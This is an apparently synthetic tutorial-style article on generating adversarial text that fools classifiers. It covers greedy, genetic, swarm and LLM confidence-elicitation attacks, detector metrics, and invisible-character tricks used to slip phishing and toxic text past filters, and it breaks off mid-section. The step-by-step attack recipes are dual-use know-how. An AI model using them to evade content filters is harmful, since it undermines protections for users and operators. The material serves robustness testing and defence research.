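# Genetic Algorithms and Reinforcement Learning for Crafting Hard-to-Detect Adversarial Text

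## What an adversarial text example is, and two meanings of "hard to detect"

An adversarial text example is a text edited so that a machine-learning model misjudges it, even though its meaning, and so its correct label, stays the same. The models here are text classifiers, which sort reviews into positive and negative, news items into topics, or messages into spam and legitimate mail. A program usually does the editing by trying replacements, submitting the altered text to the classifier and keeping the changes that move the prediction. Genetic algorithms and reinforcement learning are two ways to organise this trial and error.

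Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) give a short example in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*. They attacked a version of BERT, a widely used neural language model, that they had tuned to rate film reviews. It correctly rated "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" as negative. Changing "film" to "films" flipped the prediction to positive, though any reader would still see the review as negative.

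Operators of filters against spam, toxic comments or misinformation have the best reason to run such attacks, because their opponents will run them anyway. *Fall of Giants* (2021) describes a phishing campaign from late 2018 in which attackers got malicious links past the checks in Microsoft's Office 365 by inserting zero-width characters, which take up no space on the screen. Operators who attack their own filter first learn how many bad texts get through and how many attempts each one takes. Researchers have done the same from outside, against fake-news detectors, spam filters and Google's Perspective, which scores comments for toxicity. But most measurements come from public datasets for sentiment, topic and textual entailment (deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither).

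### The formal definition

Write $f$ for the victim model, the classifier under attack, and $f(x)$ for the class it predicts for a text $x$. Let $C_1, \dots, C_n$ be constraints: yes-or-no tests that compare the original with the edited text and return 1 for a pass. Yin, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ADDMU*, count $x^*$ as an adversarial example of $x$ when

$$f(x^*) \neq f(x) \quad \text{and} \quad C_i(x, x^*) = 1 \ \text{ for every } i = 1, \dots, n.$$

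This is the untargeted version, in which any change of class will do. A targeted attack has to produce one particular class.

Only the constraints require the meaning to stay the same. Without them the definition is trivial, since anyone can change a prediction by replacing a positive review with a negative one. Morris and colleagues sort the constraints into four kinds: semantics (the meaning survives), grammaticality, overlap (few characters differ) and non-suspicion (the text looks unmodified). Which of these an attacker needs depends on the task. Someone trying to get a copied essay past a plagiarism checker needs good grammar. Someone sharing pirated documents with disguised text does not need to avoid suspicion, because the people downloading them know about the disguise and don't mind.

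A program can't consult a reader at every step, so it uses automatic stand-ins, such as a similarity score between two sentences. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) includes such a stand-in in its definition of an adversarial example, replacing the separate tests with a single "proxy distance" that must stay below a limit. Proxies can fail, as in an attack shown by Yin and colleagues that changed "a bright sheen" to "a bad sheen" in a film review. The classifier switched from positive to negative, which was correct for the new text, but the attack still counted as a success.

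The formula has a second gap, which is that it compares $f(x^*)$ with $f(x)$ and leaves out the true label. Attackers close this gap by starting only from texts that the victim classifies correctly, so that a changed prediction is wrong as long as the true label stays the same. The label usually stays the same if the meaning does, but not always. Morris and colleagues point out that replacing "why" with "wherefore" preserves the meaning but changes the correct answer if the task is to tell Modern from Early Modern English.

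### Why text is not like images

The idea came from image recognition. A photograph is a grid of numbers that can vary almost continuously, and an attacker can shift thousands of them by amounts too small for anyone to notice. *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?*, a page in the documentation of TextAttack, an open-source library of text attacks, shows a picture of a pig that a classifier mistakes for an airliner after a little noise is added, even though the two pictures look the same to a person.

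Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, explain why this does not carry over to text. Words are discrete, so nothing lies between "film" and "films". An attacker who knows an image model's internals can compute a gradient, the direction to change each pixel to increase the model's error, but no such direction exists for a word. Readers can also see every replacement, and a single one can reverse a document's meaning. One workaround is to treat words as points in a numerical space and move each to a near neighbour, but replacing every word in a sentence this way makes it read badly.

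The remaining task is to search through combinations of replacements. If ten words in a sentence have eight permitted replacements each, and each word may also stay as it is, there are 9^10 versions, or about 3.5 billion. No attacker can try them all, so there is interest in methods that search them efficiently.

The rule that every edit is visible has one exception. In *Bad Characters*, Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021) changed the codes that computers use to store text without changing how the words look on screen. The Latin and Cyrillic letters "a" look identical but have different codes, and some other codes produce no visible mark at all. By adding extra letters to "You are a coward and a fool", each hidden by a backspace after it, they lowered a classifier's toxicity score from 96.8% to 8.2%.

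### Access, queries and success

An attacker with white-box access knows the victim model's parameters. An attacker with black-box access sees only the model's outputs, which are either the probability of each class (score-based access) or just the predicted class (hard-label access).

Access to scores matters because it lets the attacker learn from failed attempts. If a replacement lowers the victim's confidence in "negative" from 78% to 70%, an attacker who sees scores knows that the edit helped and can build on it, while one who sees only labels gets "negative" both times. Still, having only labels can be a small handicap. On a targeted entailment task, Boucher and colleagues reached success rates of up to 80.0% with probabilities and up to 79.6% with labels only. They tested 100 sentences and used hidden-character edits, so the result may not hold for word replacements, where most single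 edits leave the label unchanged.

Each submission of a text to the victim is a query. Queries take time and often cost money, and a long run of near-identical messages may expose the attacker.

The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified texts for which the attack finds an adversarial example within its constraints. TextAttack gives the example of a run on 200 film reviews. The victim model misclassified 43 of them from the start, so the attack tried only the other 157. It succeeded on 128 and failed on 29, a success rate of 128/157, or 81.5%. After-attack accuracy is the share of all texts that the victim still classifies correctly after the attack, here 29/200, or 14.5%. Both numbers are hard to interpret without knowing the constraints, because looser constraints allow more edits and raise the success rate even if the search is no better.

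### Hard to detect for whom?

"Hard to detect" can mean that a human reader notices nothing wrong, or that an automatic detector, a separate test for whether someone has tampered with an input, does not flag it. Published claims mix the two meanings, but a text that fools human readers may not evade a detector, and vice versa.

The largest body of evidence here on human readers comes from Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*. They showed 378 people original and edited reviews of at most 50 words and asked whether a person had written each text or a computer had altered it. Participants suspected 60.33% of the adversarial texts and 21.43% of the untouched originals. To pass as natural, an attack would have to lower suspicion to the rate for originals. If half of the texts are adversarial, these rates mean that about 69% of answers are correct. Morris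 and colleagues found 69.2% in a smaller test of one attack, where guessing would give 50%. People therefore detect adversarial text more often than chance, but far from reliably.

Of the nine attacks in the larger study, the least suspicious was a fast genetic attack, at 46.5%. The most suspicious, at 68.5%, was also evolutionary, so the type of search method alone is a poor guide to how suspicious an attack is. The comparison also somewhat favors the genetic attack, because suspicion grew with the number of altered words. That attack could change at most 20% of the words, while the study included texts from most other attacks with up to 40% changed.

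How natural a text looks also depends on where it appears. A clumsy sentence that would stand out in an academic paper looks normal in a child's homework. Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, question whether security research should require imperceptible edits at all. The requirement is surely too strong for some threats, as with the pirated documents. It seems right for fake news or phishing, because the text must get past the filter and then convince somebody.

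A news item from Yin and colleagues shows how the two meanings can differ. The original, which calls Cisco "the company", reports that it will invest $12 million over five years in a research centre in Tokyo. The victim assigns this text to the correct topic with 71% confidence. Replacing "company" with "firm" makes the victim pick a wrong topic with 63% confidence, and the new sentence still reads well. A longer search produced another version, in which the company "mentioned" that it will invest the money over five "decades". The victim misclassifies this version with 95% confidence.

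A crude detector might flag every text on which the victim's confidence falls below 70%. It would pass the original and flag the version with "firm", a word no reader would question. It would also pass the version with the decades, by a wider margin than the original. Yin and colleagues present these high-confidence examples as hard for people to spot, but this one doesn't seem hard to spot, because "mentioned it will invest" is odd English and fifty years is an odd period for a $12 million investment.

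Hidden characters are the extreme case of text that passes the human test but fails the automatic one. Readers can't see them, however carefully they read, but a program that inspects the stored codes can find them. *Most Text-Based ML Systems Are Broken*, the companion website to *Bad Characters*, has a tool where anyone can paste a string to check it. Plain misspellings tend to fail both tests, since both readers and spellcheckers notice them.

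### Measuring a detector

A detector typically gives each text a suspicion score and flags those above a threshold. Suppose that a tester runs one on 100 adversarial and 100 clean texts and gets these (invented) counts:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Clean | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The true positive rate is the share of adversarial texts that the detector flags, here 60/100 or 60%. The false positive rate is the share of clean texts that it flags by mistake, 10/100 or 10%. Precision is the share of flagged texts that really are adversarial, 60/70 or about 86%. F1 combines precision and the true positive rate in their harmonic mean, which stays low if either is low:

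$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.857 \times 0.60}{0.857 + 0.60} \approx 0.71.$$

All of these depend on where the tester sets the threshold. AUC avoids this because it is the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold. It equals the probability that the detector scores a random adversarial text as more suspicious than a random clean one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1, though many papers report it as a percentage.

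Experiments conventionally use equal numbers of adversarial and clean texts, which makes precision and F1 higher than they would be if adversarial texts were rare. If the same detector screens 10,000 messages, of which 100 are adversarial, it still catches 60 of them but also flags 990 of the 9,900 clean messages. Precision falls to about 6% and F1 to about 0.10, while the true positive rate, the false positive rate and AUC do not change. Anyone considering deploying a detector should therefore look first at the false positive rate.

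The choice of metric can also turn a weak result into an alarming one. Yin and colleagues fix the threshold so that the detector flags at most 10% of clean texts, and they report that earlier detectors do "worse than random guess" on high-confidence adversarial examples, because F1 drops below 50. But 50 is the score of a detector that flags half of everything at random. One that flags a random 10% of everything gets an F1 of about 17. On film-review sentences, one of the detectors in question had an F1 of 45.0, caught 31.9% of the adversarial texts and had an AUC of 81.5. That is poor, and well above chance. (The same paper's prose describes the true positive rate in words that fit precision; the numbers in its tables follow the usual definition.)

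### Two ways to search

A genetic algorithm imitates natural selection. It maintains a population, in this case a few dozen edited versions of the same text, and ranks them by fitness, a score such as the probability that the victim model assigns to a wrong class. Fitter versions are more likely to become parents. Crossover combines two parents into a child, for instance by taking each word from one or the other at random, so a useful edit near the start of one version can join a useful edit near the end of another. Mutation then adds an edit that neither parent had. The children form the next generation, and the process repeats until some version changes the model's prediction or the attacker's budget runs out. Alzantot and colleagues chose this method for black-box attacks on text because it doesn't require gradients.

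Reinforcement learning trains a model to make a series of decisions by trial and error. At each step the model receives a state, chooses an action and gets a reward. For an attack on a classifier, the state can be the current text, the action a single edit, and the reward a number that goes up as the classifier becomes less confident in the correct class and down as the text's meaning drifts. The trained model, called the policy, uses the state to assign a probability to each possible action. Training raises the probability of actions that tend to be followed by a high total reward, so the policy can learn to make an edit that gains nothing immediately but makes a useful later edit possible.

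A genetic algorithm starts over with each text and has to query the victim model again. A reinforcement learning policy makes most of its queries during training, and the attacker can then apply it to new texts with few further queries, as long as those texts resemble the ones it was trained on.

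## Choosing the permitted edits and the simple attacks to compare with

A genetic algorithm or a trained policy decides which edits to try, but someone first has to decide which edits the attack may make. That choice can change the success rate more than the search method does. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *TextAttack*, keep the two apart by describing any attack as a combination of four parts:

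1. The goal function decides whether an edited text counts as a success. It also scores texts that fall short, usually by how far the victim's probability for the correct class has dropped.
2. The transformation proposes edits, such as replacing a word with one of its synonyms.
3. The constraints reject proposals that break a rule, such as a limit on the number of changed words.
4. The search method chooses which of the remaining edits to try and how to combine them.

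A researcher can then swap one part and keep the other three fixed. Published comparisons often change several parts at once. For example, TextFooler, a greedy attack, takes its replacement words from the same source as the genetic attack of Alzantot and colleagues, but the two use different constraints and search methods. If TextFooler succeeds more often, the cause may be its constraints rather than its search method.

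The transformation and the constraints determine the search space, the set of texts that the attack may produce. For a text of $W$ words with $T$ replacements each, *Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) gives the number of edited versions as $(T+1)^W - 1$. A typical film-review sentence has 20 words, so five replacements per word give $6^{20}$ texts including the original, or about 3.7 quadrillion. A victim model that classified 1,000 texts a second would need about 116,000 years to classify them all.

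### Where replacement words come from

Many attacks look for replacements in a word embedding, which represents each word as a list of numbers so that words from similar contexts lie close together. An ordinary embedding puts "good" near "bad" because both appear in similar sentences. Counter-fitting adjusts the numbers to pull synonyms together and push antonyms apart. The attack then takes a word's nearest neighbours as its candidate set.

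*Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang and Lee, 2022) found that most of those neighbours are not synonyms. Chiang and Lee collected 30 neighbours for each word that TextFooler had replaced in news items. On average, 0.22 of the 30 were synonyms in the right sense, 1.01 were synonyms in a different sense, 1.55 were other forms of the same word, and none were antonyms. The other 27 or so were none of these. The count probably overstates the problem, because it recognises only synonyms listed in WordNet, and nobody asked people to judge the rest, which may include usable near-synonyms. Still, the typical error from this source is a related word that doesn't fit.

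WordNet is a database of English that groups words into sets of synonyms, one set for each sense of a word. Attacks that use it tend to pool these sets and so pick synonyms for the wrong sense. In "I highly recommend it", the verb means to express a good opinion, so "commend" would do. But "recommend" can also mean to push for something, so the candidates also include "urge". Chiang and Lee checked 26,600 replacements made by PWWS, a greedy attack based on WordNet, and found that 75.4% came from a different sense and 20.2% from the right one. They used a program to identify the original word's sense, and some of its mistakes will have caused good replacements to be counted as wrong.

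HowNet describes each word by sememes, which are basic units of meaning. An attack can replace a word with any other that has the same sememes and part of speech. This test is looser than synonymy because a few general units leave out detail, so the expected error is a substitute of the same kind with a different meaning. Chiang and Lee did not include HowNet in their count, so they give no comparable error rate for it.

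The fourth source is a masked language model such as BERT, which learned to fill gaps in text. It takes the whole sentence into account, so its suggestions usually read well, but a word can fit the sentence and mean something else. If an attacker hides the last word of "I like the cat", "dog" is as good an answer as "cat". Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *BERT-ATTACK*, therefore leave the original word in place when they ask BERT for alternatives. This helped only a little in Chiang and Lee's count, where synonyms with the right sense rose from 0.08 to 0.14 per 30 candidates and antonyms from 0.06 to 0.09. (Chiang and Lee list BERT-Attack among the methods that hide the word, contrary to its own paper.) Antonyms are particularly harmful in sentiment tasks because they can reverse the correct label, and Li and colleagues use a dictionary to remove them in those tasks.

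### Filters

A part-of-speech filter keeps a replacement only if it belongs to the same word class as the original. Some versions are lenient. For example, TextAttack's default settings for BAE, another attack that gets its candidates from BERT, let nouns and verbs replace each other.

A sentence encoder turns a whole text into a list of numbers, and the filter requires a minimum similarity between the lists for the original and edited texts. A language-model check tests whether the new word is probable in its surroundings, which should catch odd wording. The simplest filter is a cap on the share of words changed. Among the attacks that Morris and colleagues rebuilt, several have no such cap, and the others set it between 20% and 50%. Nearly all the rebuilt attacks also leave function words such as "the" unchanged and change no word twice.

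Every filter makes the attack harder. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) measured this in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, which introduced TextFooler, by removing the sentence-similarity filter. The accuracy of a BERT classifier on attacked film reviews fell from 11.5% to 6.2%, and the average number of queries fell from 166 to 131. The texts also got worse. With the filter, "melrose place" became "melrose spot", and without it "melrose mise". But Chiang and Lee found that the filters also let through many bad replacements.

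### Character edits and greedy replacement

DeepWordBug inserts, deletes, replaces or swaps characters inside words, so it needs no source of synonyms. The film-review run described earlier used this attack, and TextAttack logged an average of 32.7 queries and changes to 15.5% of the words, or about three words in a 19-word review. TextBugger combines such typos with look-alike letters and a few substitute words that are close to the originals in an embedding space. Both are useful baselines because they need little computation and almost no knowledge of language, but a spellchecker can undo many of their edits.

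Greedy word replacement is the more demanding baseline. Write $F_y(x)$ for the probability that the victim assigns to the correct class $y$. TextFooler proceeds as follows:

1. Delete each word in turn, submit the shortened text and record the drop in probability, $I_i = F_y(x) - F_y(x_{\setminus i})$, where $x_{\setminus i}$ is the text without word $i$. If the deletion changes the predicted class, add the rise in the probability of the new class.
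2. Rank the words by this score and drop the function words.
3. For the top word, collect up to 50 embedding neighbours with a similarity of at least 0.7, and keep those with the same part of speech.
4. Put each one into the text, discard versions that fail the sentence-similarity filter, and submit the others to the victim.
5. If any version changes the prediction, return the one most similar to the original and stop.
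6. Otherwise keep the replacement that lowers $F_y$ the most and repeat from step 3 with the next word. If no words are left, the attack has failed.

Ranking the words in a 20-word sentence takes 20 queries, and each replacement takes up to 50 more. Jin and colleagues used this method to reduce BERT's accuracy on film reviews from 86.0% to 11.5%, changing 16.7% of the words.

BERT-Attack follows the same plan, but it ranks words by masking them instead of deleting them, and it gets the candidates for all positions from a single run of BERT. BAE ranks by deletion and can also insert new words. The settings differ a good deal. These are TextAttack's defaults, except for TextFooler, where they come from its own paper:

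| Attack | Permitted edits | Main constraints |
|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | Character edits | At most 30 character edits |
| TextBugger | Character edits, look-alike letters, 5 embedding neighbours | Sentence similarity at least 0.8 (on an angular scale) |
| TextFooler | 50 embedding neighbours | Word similarity at least 0.7, same part of speech, minimum sentence similarity |
| BERT-Attack | 48 candidates from BERT | Sentence similarity at least 0.2, at most 40% of words changed |
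| BAE | 50 candidates from BERT | Sentence similarity at least 0.936, lenient part-of-speech filter |

BERT-Attack and BAE both use a sentence-similarity filter, but a threshold of 0.2 rejects almost nothing that differs from the original by a few words. Unless the threshold is given, such a filter is little evidence that an attack preserves meaning.

On Yelp reviews, Li and colleagues report that BERT-Attack reduced a classifier's accuracy from 95.6% to 5.1% with 273 queries per text. TextFooler reduced it to 6.6% with 743 queries, and the genetic attack of Alzantot and colleagues reduced it only to 31.0% with 6,137. The three attacks used different candidates and constraints, so we can't tell from these results whether the genetic attack did worse because of a poor search or a strict set of rules.

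### The same search space for every method

Yoo and colleagues separated the effect of the search method from the effect of the permitted edits. They defined three search spaces, with candidates from counter-fitted embeddings, HowNet and WordNet, and gave each a fixed set of filters with a similarity threshold of 0.9. Within each space, they tested every search method on the same texts and victim models, using the same scoring rule. The victims were BERT and an LSTM, an older kind of neural network. Both classified Yelp reviews and short film reviews, and BERT also did a textual entailment task, which made 15 settings across the three search spaces. The researchers also changed the genetic algorithm's crossover so that it could not produce texts that broke the constraints.

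Besides greedy attacks with a word ranking, they tested a full greedy search, which considers every replacement at every position before each edit. Beam search does the same but carries several partly edited texts forward, in this case up to eight. Particle swarm optimisation, like a genetic algorithm, maintains a population, and it pulls each member towards the best versions found so far. The table gives the results for BERT in the WordNet space, with average queries per successful attack:

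| Search method | Film reviews: success | Queries | Yelp: success | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, ranked by deletion | 54.0% | 40 | 54.3% | 238 |
| Full greedy | 59.4% | 69 | 63.2% | 1,480 |
| Beam search, 8 texts | 65.8% | 303 | 67.3% | 9,674 |
| Genetic algorithm | 65.6% | 1,063 | 62.1% | 8,257 |
| Particle swarm | 65.4% | 2,078 | 74.9% | 28,971 |

The genetic algorithm had a higher success rate than the eight-text beam search in only one of the 15 settings, and it used more queries in 11 of them. Yoo and colleagues conclude that it is generally the worse choice, which seems fair. They also write that it often does worse than simple greedy methods in both success and speed, but their results support this only in part. The genetic algorithm had a higher success rate than full greedy search in 10 of the 15 settings, mostly by less than three percentage points, and a lower one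 in the other five, all on the long Yelp reviews. It beat the greedy attack ranked by deletion in 14 settings, but used about 4 to 35 times as many queries.

An attacker who can make only a limited number of queries has little reason to choose a population method. When Yoo and colleagues capped the number of queries on the two review datasets, the ranked greedy attacks did best at low caps, full greedy and beam search overtook them as the cap rose, and both population methods lagged behind. Beam search also changed the fewest words. Yoo and colleagues recommend beam search for texts of a sentence or two and ranked greedy attacks for longer ones.

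They suggest that such simple methods do so well because the problem may be approximately submodular, meaning that an edit helps less when other edits are already in place. If edits rarely depend on each other to work, a method that takes the best one at each step will not miss much, and crossover can find few useful combinations that this method would overlook. This explanation is a conjecture, and the experiment tested only one genetic algorithm with one set of parameters, so a better-designed one could do better.

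The choice of search space mattered more than the choice of search method. On film reviews with BERT as the victim, every search method scored between 17.0% and 21.8% with the embedding candidates. With HowNet candidates, the same genetic algorithm went from 21.8% to 80.0%, because the HowNet space permits many more edits. Its filters don't limit the distance between two words in the embedding.

Ranking words by importance mainly reduces the number of edits, which matters when the text should look untouched. Jin and colleagues called ranking crucial because accuracy under attack rose from 11.5% to 68.3% when they replaced words in random order, but they held the share of changed words fixed. Yoo and colleagues let the attack continue through the whole text. With embedding or WordNet candidates, random order then lowered the success rate by less than four percentage points compared with ranking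 by deletion, though with HowNet the loss was almost 20 points.

Some comparisons still change both the search method and the search space. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, 2026) presents a genetic attack that in the best case reduced a victim model's accuracy from 76.8% to 5.8%, while BAE reduced it to 27.6%. The genetic attack's search may well be better, but this comparison can't establish that, because the attack applies no part-of-speech or similarity filter and changed almost twice as many words as BAE. A fair test of any genetic or learned attack would run it alongside a ranked greedy attack and a beam search, all with the same candidates, filters and number of queries.

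### When the victim returns no probabilities

All of these methods rely on the victim's scores. A large language model behind a commercial interface may return only text, which leaves the attacker with just a label. Hard-label attacks therefore start from a text that already fools the victim and then improve it. SSPAttack, for instance, finds such a text by replacing many words at once until the prediction changes, and then uses up queries checking that the prediction stays wrong as it improves the text.

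Formento, Foo and Ng (2025), in *Confidence Elicitation*, try something simpler, which is to ask the model how sure it is. Their first prompt requests several guesses at the answer, 20 for sentiment and news topics. A second prompt asks for the confidence in each guess, on a five-step scale from "Highest" to "Lowest". The attacker converts these words to points from 5 to 1 and adds them up by class, on top of a small starting value. If $\alpha_c$ is the total for class $c$, its estimated probability is

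$$\mu_c = \frac{\alpha_c}{\sum_j \alpha_j}.$$

The attack then chooses up to five words at random, tries embedding neighbours for each, and keeps a replacement if it lowers the estimate for the correct class. In one example, a review calls a film "a refreshingly serious look at young women". Changing "refreshingly" to "blithely" left the label positive but raised the estimate for "negative" from 0.13 to 0.33. Changing "look" to "heed" then raised it to 0.78 and flipped the label, but the resulting phrase, "a blithely serious heed at young women", is not natural English.

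Formento and colleagues tested two small open models, LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B, on sentiment, news topics and yes-or-no questions that require some reasoning. Their attack had the highest success rate in all six combinations of model and task. On LLaMA it reached 19.7%, 30.7% and 45.7% on the three tasks, compared with 9.7%, 26.7% and 29.7% for SSPAttack. These rates are far below what greedy attacks achieve on BERT, but the attack could change at most five words.

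The saving in queries is less clear than the paper suggests. When attacks on LLaMA's sentiment predictions succeeded, the new attack took 26 queries on average and SSPAttack took 83. Averaged over all attempts, including failures, the new attack took 22 and SSPAttack took 11, and by this measure the new attack needed more queries in four of the six combinations. SSPAttack probably stops early when its first heavy edit fails to change the prediction. The average over all attempts is more useful to someone who pays for every query.

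The stated confidence does not have to be very accurate. On the reasoning questions, it separated right from wrong answers only moderately well (AUC 0.66 for LLaMA), yet the attack succeeded most often there. One likely reason is that LLaMA answered only about 60% of those questions correctly before the attack, so many of its correct answers may have been easy to overturn. It is uncertain whether the method works as well on much larger models. Formento and colleagues expect it to improve as models become better at judging their own answers, and believe it does not depend on the search method. If so, the estimated probability could also serve as the fitness in a genetic algorithm, though this would require two prompts for every text in the population.

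## Running a genetic search

Most later genetic attacks on text classifiers modify or are compared with the one Alzantot and colleagues published in 2018. It is a score-based attack that works towards a target class, which in a two-class task is the wrong class.

### The original algorithm

A routine called Perturb makes all the edits. It takes a text, which may already contain changes, and replaces one word:

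1. Pick a word at random, favouring words with many neighbours in a counter-fitted embedding. Articles and prepositions are off limits.
2. List the word's eight nearest neighbours and drop those more than 0.5 away.
3. Rank the rest with a language model by how well they fit the surrounding words, and keep the best four.
4. Submit the text to the victim with each of the four in place, and return the version with the highest probability for the target class.

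The search around this routine runs in generations:

1. Apply Perturb to the original text 60 times. The results, each with one changed word, form the first generation.
2. Score every member. The fitness $F_i$ of member $i$ is the victim's probability for the target class.
3. If the victim puts the fittest member in the target class, return that text and stop.
4. Otherwise copy the fittest member unchanged into the next generation.
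5. Fill the other 59 places with children. For each child, draw two parents, giving member $i$ the chance $p_i = F_i / \sum_j F_j$. Take each word of the child from one parent or the other with equal probability, then apply Perturb to the child once.
6. Return to step 2, and give up after 20 generations.

The attack also fails if it changes more than 20% of the words in a film review, or 25% in an entailment task.

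Because the fittest member always survives, the best score can't fall from one generation to the next. The Perturb call in step 5 is the mutation. It is less random than mutation usually is, because it picks a word at random but then uses the best of four replacements. The first generation comes from applying Perturb to the original text, where the same word always gets the same replacement, so it can't have more distinct members than the text has replaceable words. For a nine-word sentence, most of the 60 members must be duplicates.

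Each member takes up to four queries, since Perturb has already obtained the winner's fitness. A run of all 20 generations therefore takes close to 5,000 queries.

### One generation by hand

Suppose a film-review classifier gives a 10% probability of "positive" to this 15-word text: "The plot is dull, the acting is weak and the jokes rarely land with anyone." The attacker wants the label "positive" and uses a population of three. All the probabilities in this example are invented.

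| Member | Edit | Probability of "positive" | Chance of being drawn as a parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | dull → drab | 0.30 | 40% |
| B | weak → feeble | 0.25 | 33% |
| C | jokes → gags | 0.20 | 27% |

No member has reached 0.5, so the search goes on. A moves to the next generation unchanged, which leaves room for two children.

For the first child, the draw picks A and B. They agree on 13 of the 15 words, so only two coin tosses matter. Both tosses favour A, so the child starts as a copy of A. Perturb then changes "plot" to "storyline", which raises the probability to 0.34.

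For the second child, the algorithm draws B and C as parents. The tosses select "feeble" from B and "gags" from C, a combination that occurs one time in four. The text reads "The plot is dull, the acting is feeble and the gags rarely land with anyone", and its probability is 0.46. Perturb selects "rarely", compares four substitutes and chooses "seldom", which raises the probability to 0.55. When the algorithm scores the new generation, it finds this text and stops. Three of the 15 words have changed, which is exactly the 20% limit.

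A greedy attack could fail on the same text. Suppose it ranks "dull" first, replaces it with "drab" to bring the probability to 0.30, and never undoes the change. Adding "gags" brings the probability to 0.38, and adding "feeble" brings it to 0.42, which uses up the limit of three changes. "Drab" was the best single edit, but it makes the other two less effective, since they reach 0.46 together without it. Crossover found the pair because B and C had stayed in the population despite their lower scores.

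A beam search that kept all three texts would also have found the pair. The advantage over the greedy attack comes from keeping several partly edited texts, and crossover is only one way to use them. In tests by Yoo and colleagues, the genetic algorithm rarely beat a beam search that kept eight texts, so crossover itself probably doesn't often help against real classifiers.

### How much the population helped

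Alzantot and colleagues attacked 1,000 film reviews from IMDB, limited to 100 words each, and succeeded on 97% of them while changing 14.7% of the words on average. Repeatedly applying Perturb to a single text, without a population, succeeded on 52% and changed 19% of the words. A successful attack took 43.5 seconds on one graphics card. The genetic attack succeeded on 70% of 500 sentence pairs from SNLI, an entailment dataset, and changed 23% of the words. It could edit only the second sentence of each pair, the hypothesis.

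The population accounts for only part of the gap between 97% and 52%. Repeated Perturb picks words almost at random, and on a 100-word review it reaches the limit of 20 changes after about 80 queries. The genetic search can make 60 times as many. A greedy attack that ranks the words first would have been a stronger baseline, but the paper did not include one.

The victim models were also weak by later standards. The sentiment classifier was a small LSTM with 128 units and 90% accuracy. The entailment classifier, a feed-forward network with 83% accuracy, starts by adding up the word vectors of each sentence, which loses the word order. Zang, Qi and colleagues (2019) ran the same attack on BERT in *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization*. It succeeded on 87.5% of IMDB reviews, 66.2% of the short film-review sentences in SST-2 and 44.3% of SNLI pairs.

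In one of the original examples, the first sentence of the pair describes a runner in purple who "strives for the finish line", and the hypothesis reads "A runner wants to head for the finish line." The victim model labels the pair as entailment with 86% confidence. Replacing "runner" with "racer" changes the label to contradiction with only 43% confidence, which is enough because it is the highest of the three classes. The search stops as soon as the label changes, without raising the confidence further, which affects how easily a detector can spot the result.

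### Several aims at once

Fitness in the original algorithm is the victim's probability alone. An attacker who also cares about meaning could add a similarity score, but would then have to decide how to weight the two. Multi-objective methods avoid this decision. One text dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. If text P moves the victim's probability by 0.6 and has a similarity of 0.7, and text Q moves it by 0.4 with a similarity of 0.9, neither dominates and both survive. Both dominate a text with 0.3 and 0.6. The survey *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI* (2026) lists effectiveness, stealth, validity and cost as objectives an attacker can trade off this way.

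*Adversarial Black-Box Attacks On Text Classifiers Using Multi-Objective Genetic Optimization* (Mathai, Khare and colleagues, 2020) uses three objectives: the absolute change in the victim's probability, the number of words that still match the original position by position, and the similarity that a sentence encoder assigns to the two texts. NSGA-II, a standard method, then selects from parents and children together. It ranks texts that no other text dominates first, and breaks ties in favour of those whose scores differ most from their neighbours', which preserves variety. The population has 64 members and the search runs for at most 60 rounds.

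The first objective has a flaw, at least as printed. It uses the absolute change, so an edit that raises the victim model's confidence in the correct class also counts as progress. This matters little if that confidence starts near 100%, because it has almost no room to rise.

Mathai and colleagues also mutate sentences differently, using a sequence-to-sequence network, which reads one sentence and writes another. They trained it to reproduce its input, and they pick at random from its five most probable outputs. The top output is usually the original sentence, and the other four tend to differ from it by a word or two that the network scored as likely in context. In a combined mode, half of the population gets typing errors instead, such as two swapped letters or a letter replaced by one from a neighbouring key.

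The table shows average success rates over three LSTM-based victims on SST-2, calculated from the paper's figures for each victim:

| Mutation | Words only | Words and typing errors |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding neighbours | 39.3% | 63.3% |
| Sequence-to-sequence network | 50.3% | 65.7% |

DeepWordBug, the only rival attack in the experiment, had a success rate of 43.9%. The network clearly helps when the attack may change only whole words. Typing errors help more, and once the attack allows them, the network adds just 2.4 points. The attack's 65.7% success rate therefore depends heavily on edits that a spellchecker could reverse. It changed about two words per SST-2 sentence, while DeepWordBug changed almost six. On IMDB, the combined attack succeeded on only 36.5% of the reviews and DeepWordBug on 18.1%.

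### A swarm in place of a population

Particle swarm optimisation was developed for problems with continuous variables, where each member of the swarm has a position and a velocity. Zang and colleagues adapted it to text. In their version, a position is a sentence, and the velocity has one number per word that controls how likely that word is to change.

The swarm starts with 60 copies of the original, each with one random replacement. Every member remembers the best version of itself so far, and the swarm remembers the best version overall. "Best" again means the highest probability for the target class. In each round the velocity of word $d$ becomes

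$$v_d \leftarrow \omega v_d + (1-\omega)\,[\,I(p_d, x_d) + I(g_d, x_d)\,],$$

where $x_d$ is the current word, $p_d$ is the word at that position in the member's own best version, and $g_d$ is the word there in the swarm's best. The paper defines $I$ as 1 if the two words match and −1 if they differ. The signs look reversed, because they would make a member less likely to copy a word that it lacks, and the point of the method is to move towards the best versions.

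A member then moves in two steps. With a probability that falls from 0.8 to 0.2 over the run, it moves towards its own best version, copying each word with a probability that increases with $v_d$. With a probability that rises from 0.2 to 0.8, it does the same towards the swarm's best. Members therefore explore separately at first and gather later. Finally, each member may mutate, with probability

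$$P_m = \max\left(0,\ 1 - 2\,\frac{\text{words changed}}{\text{words in the text}}\right).$$

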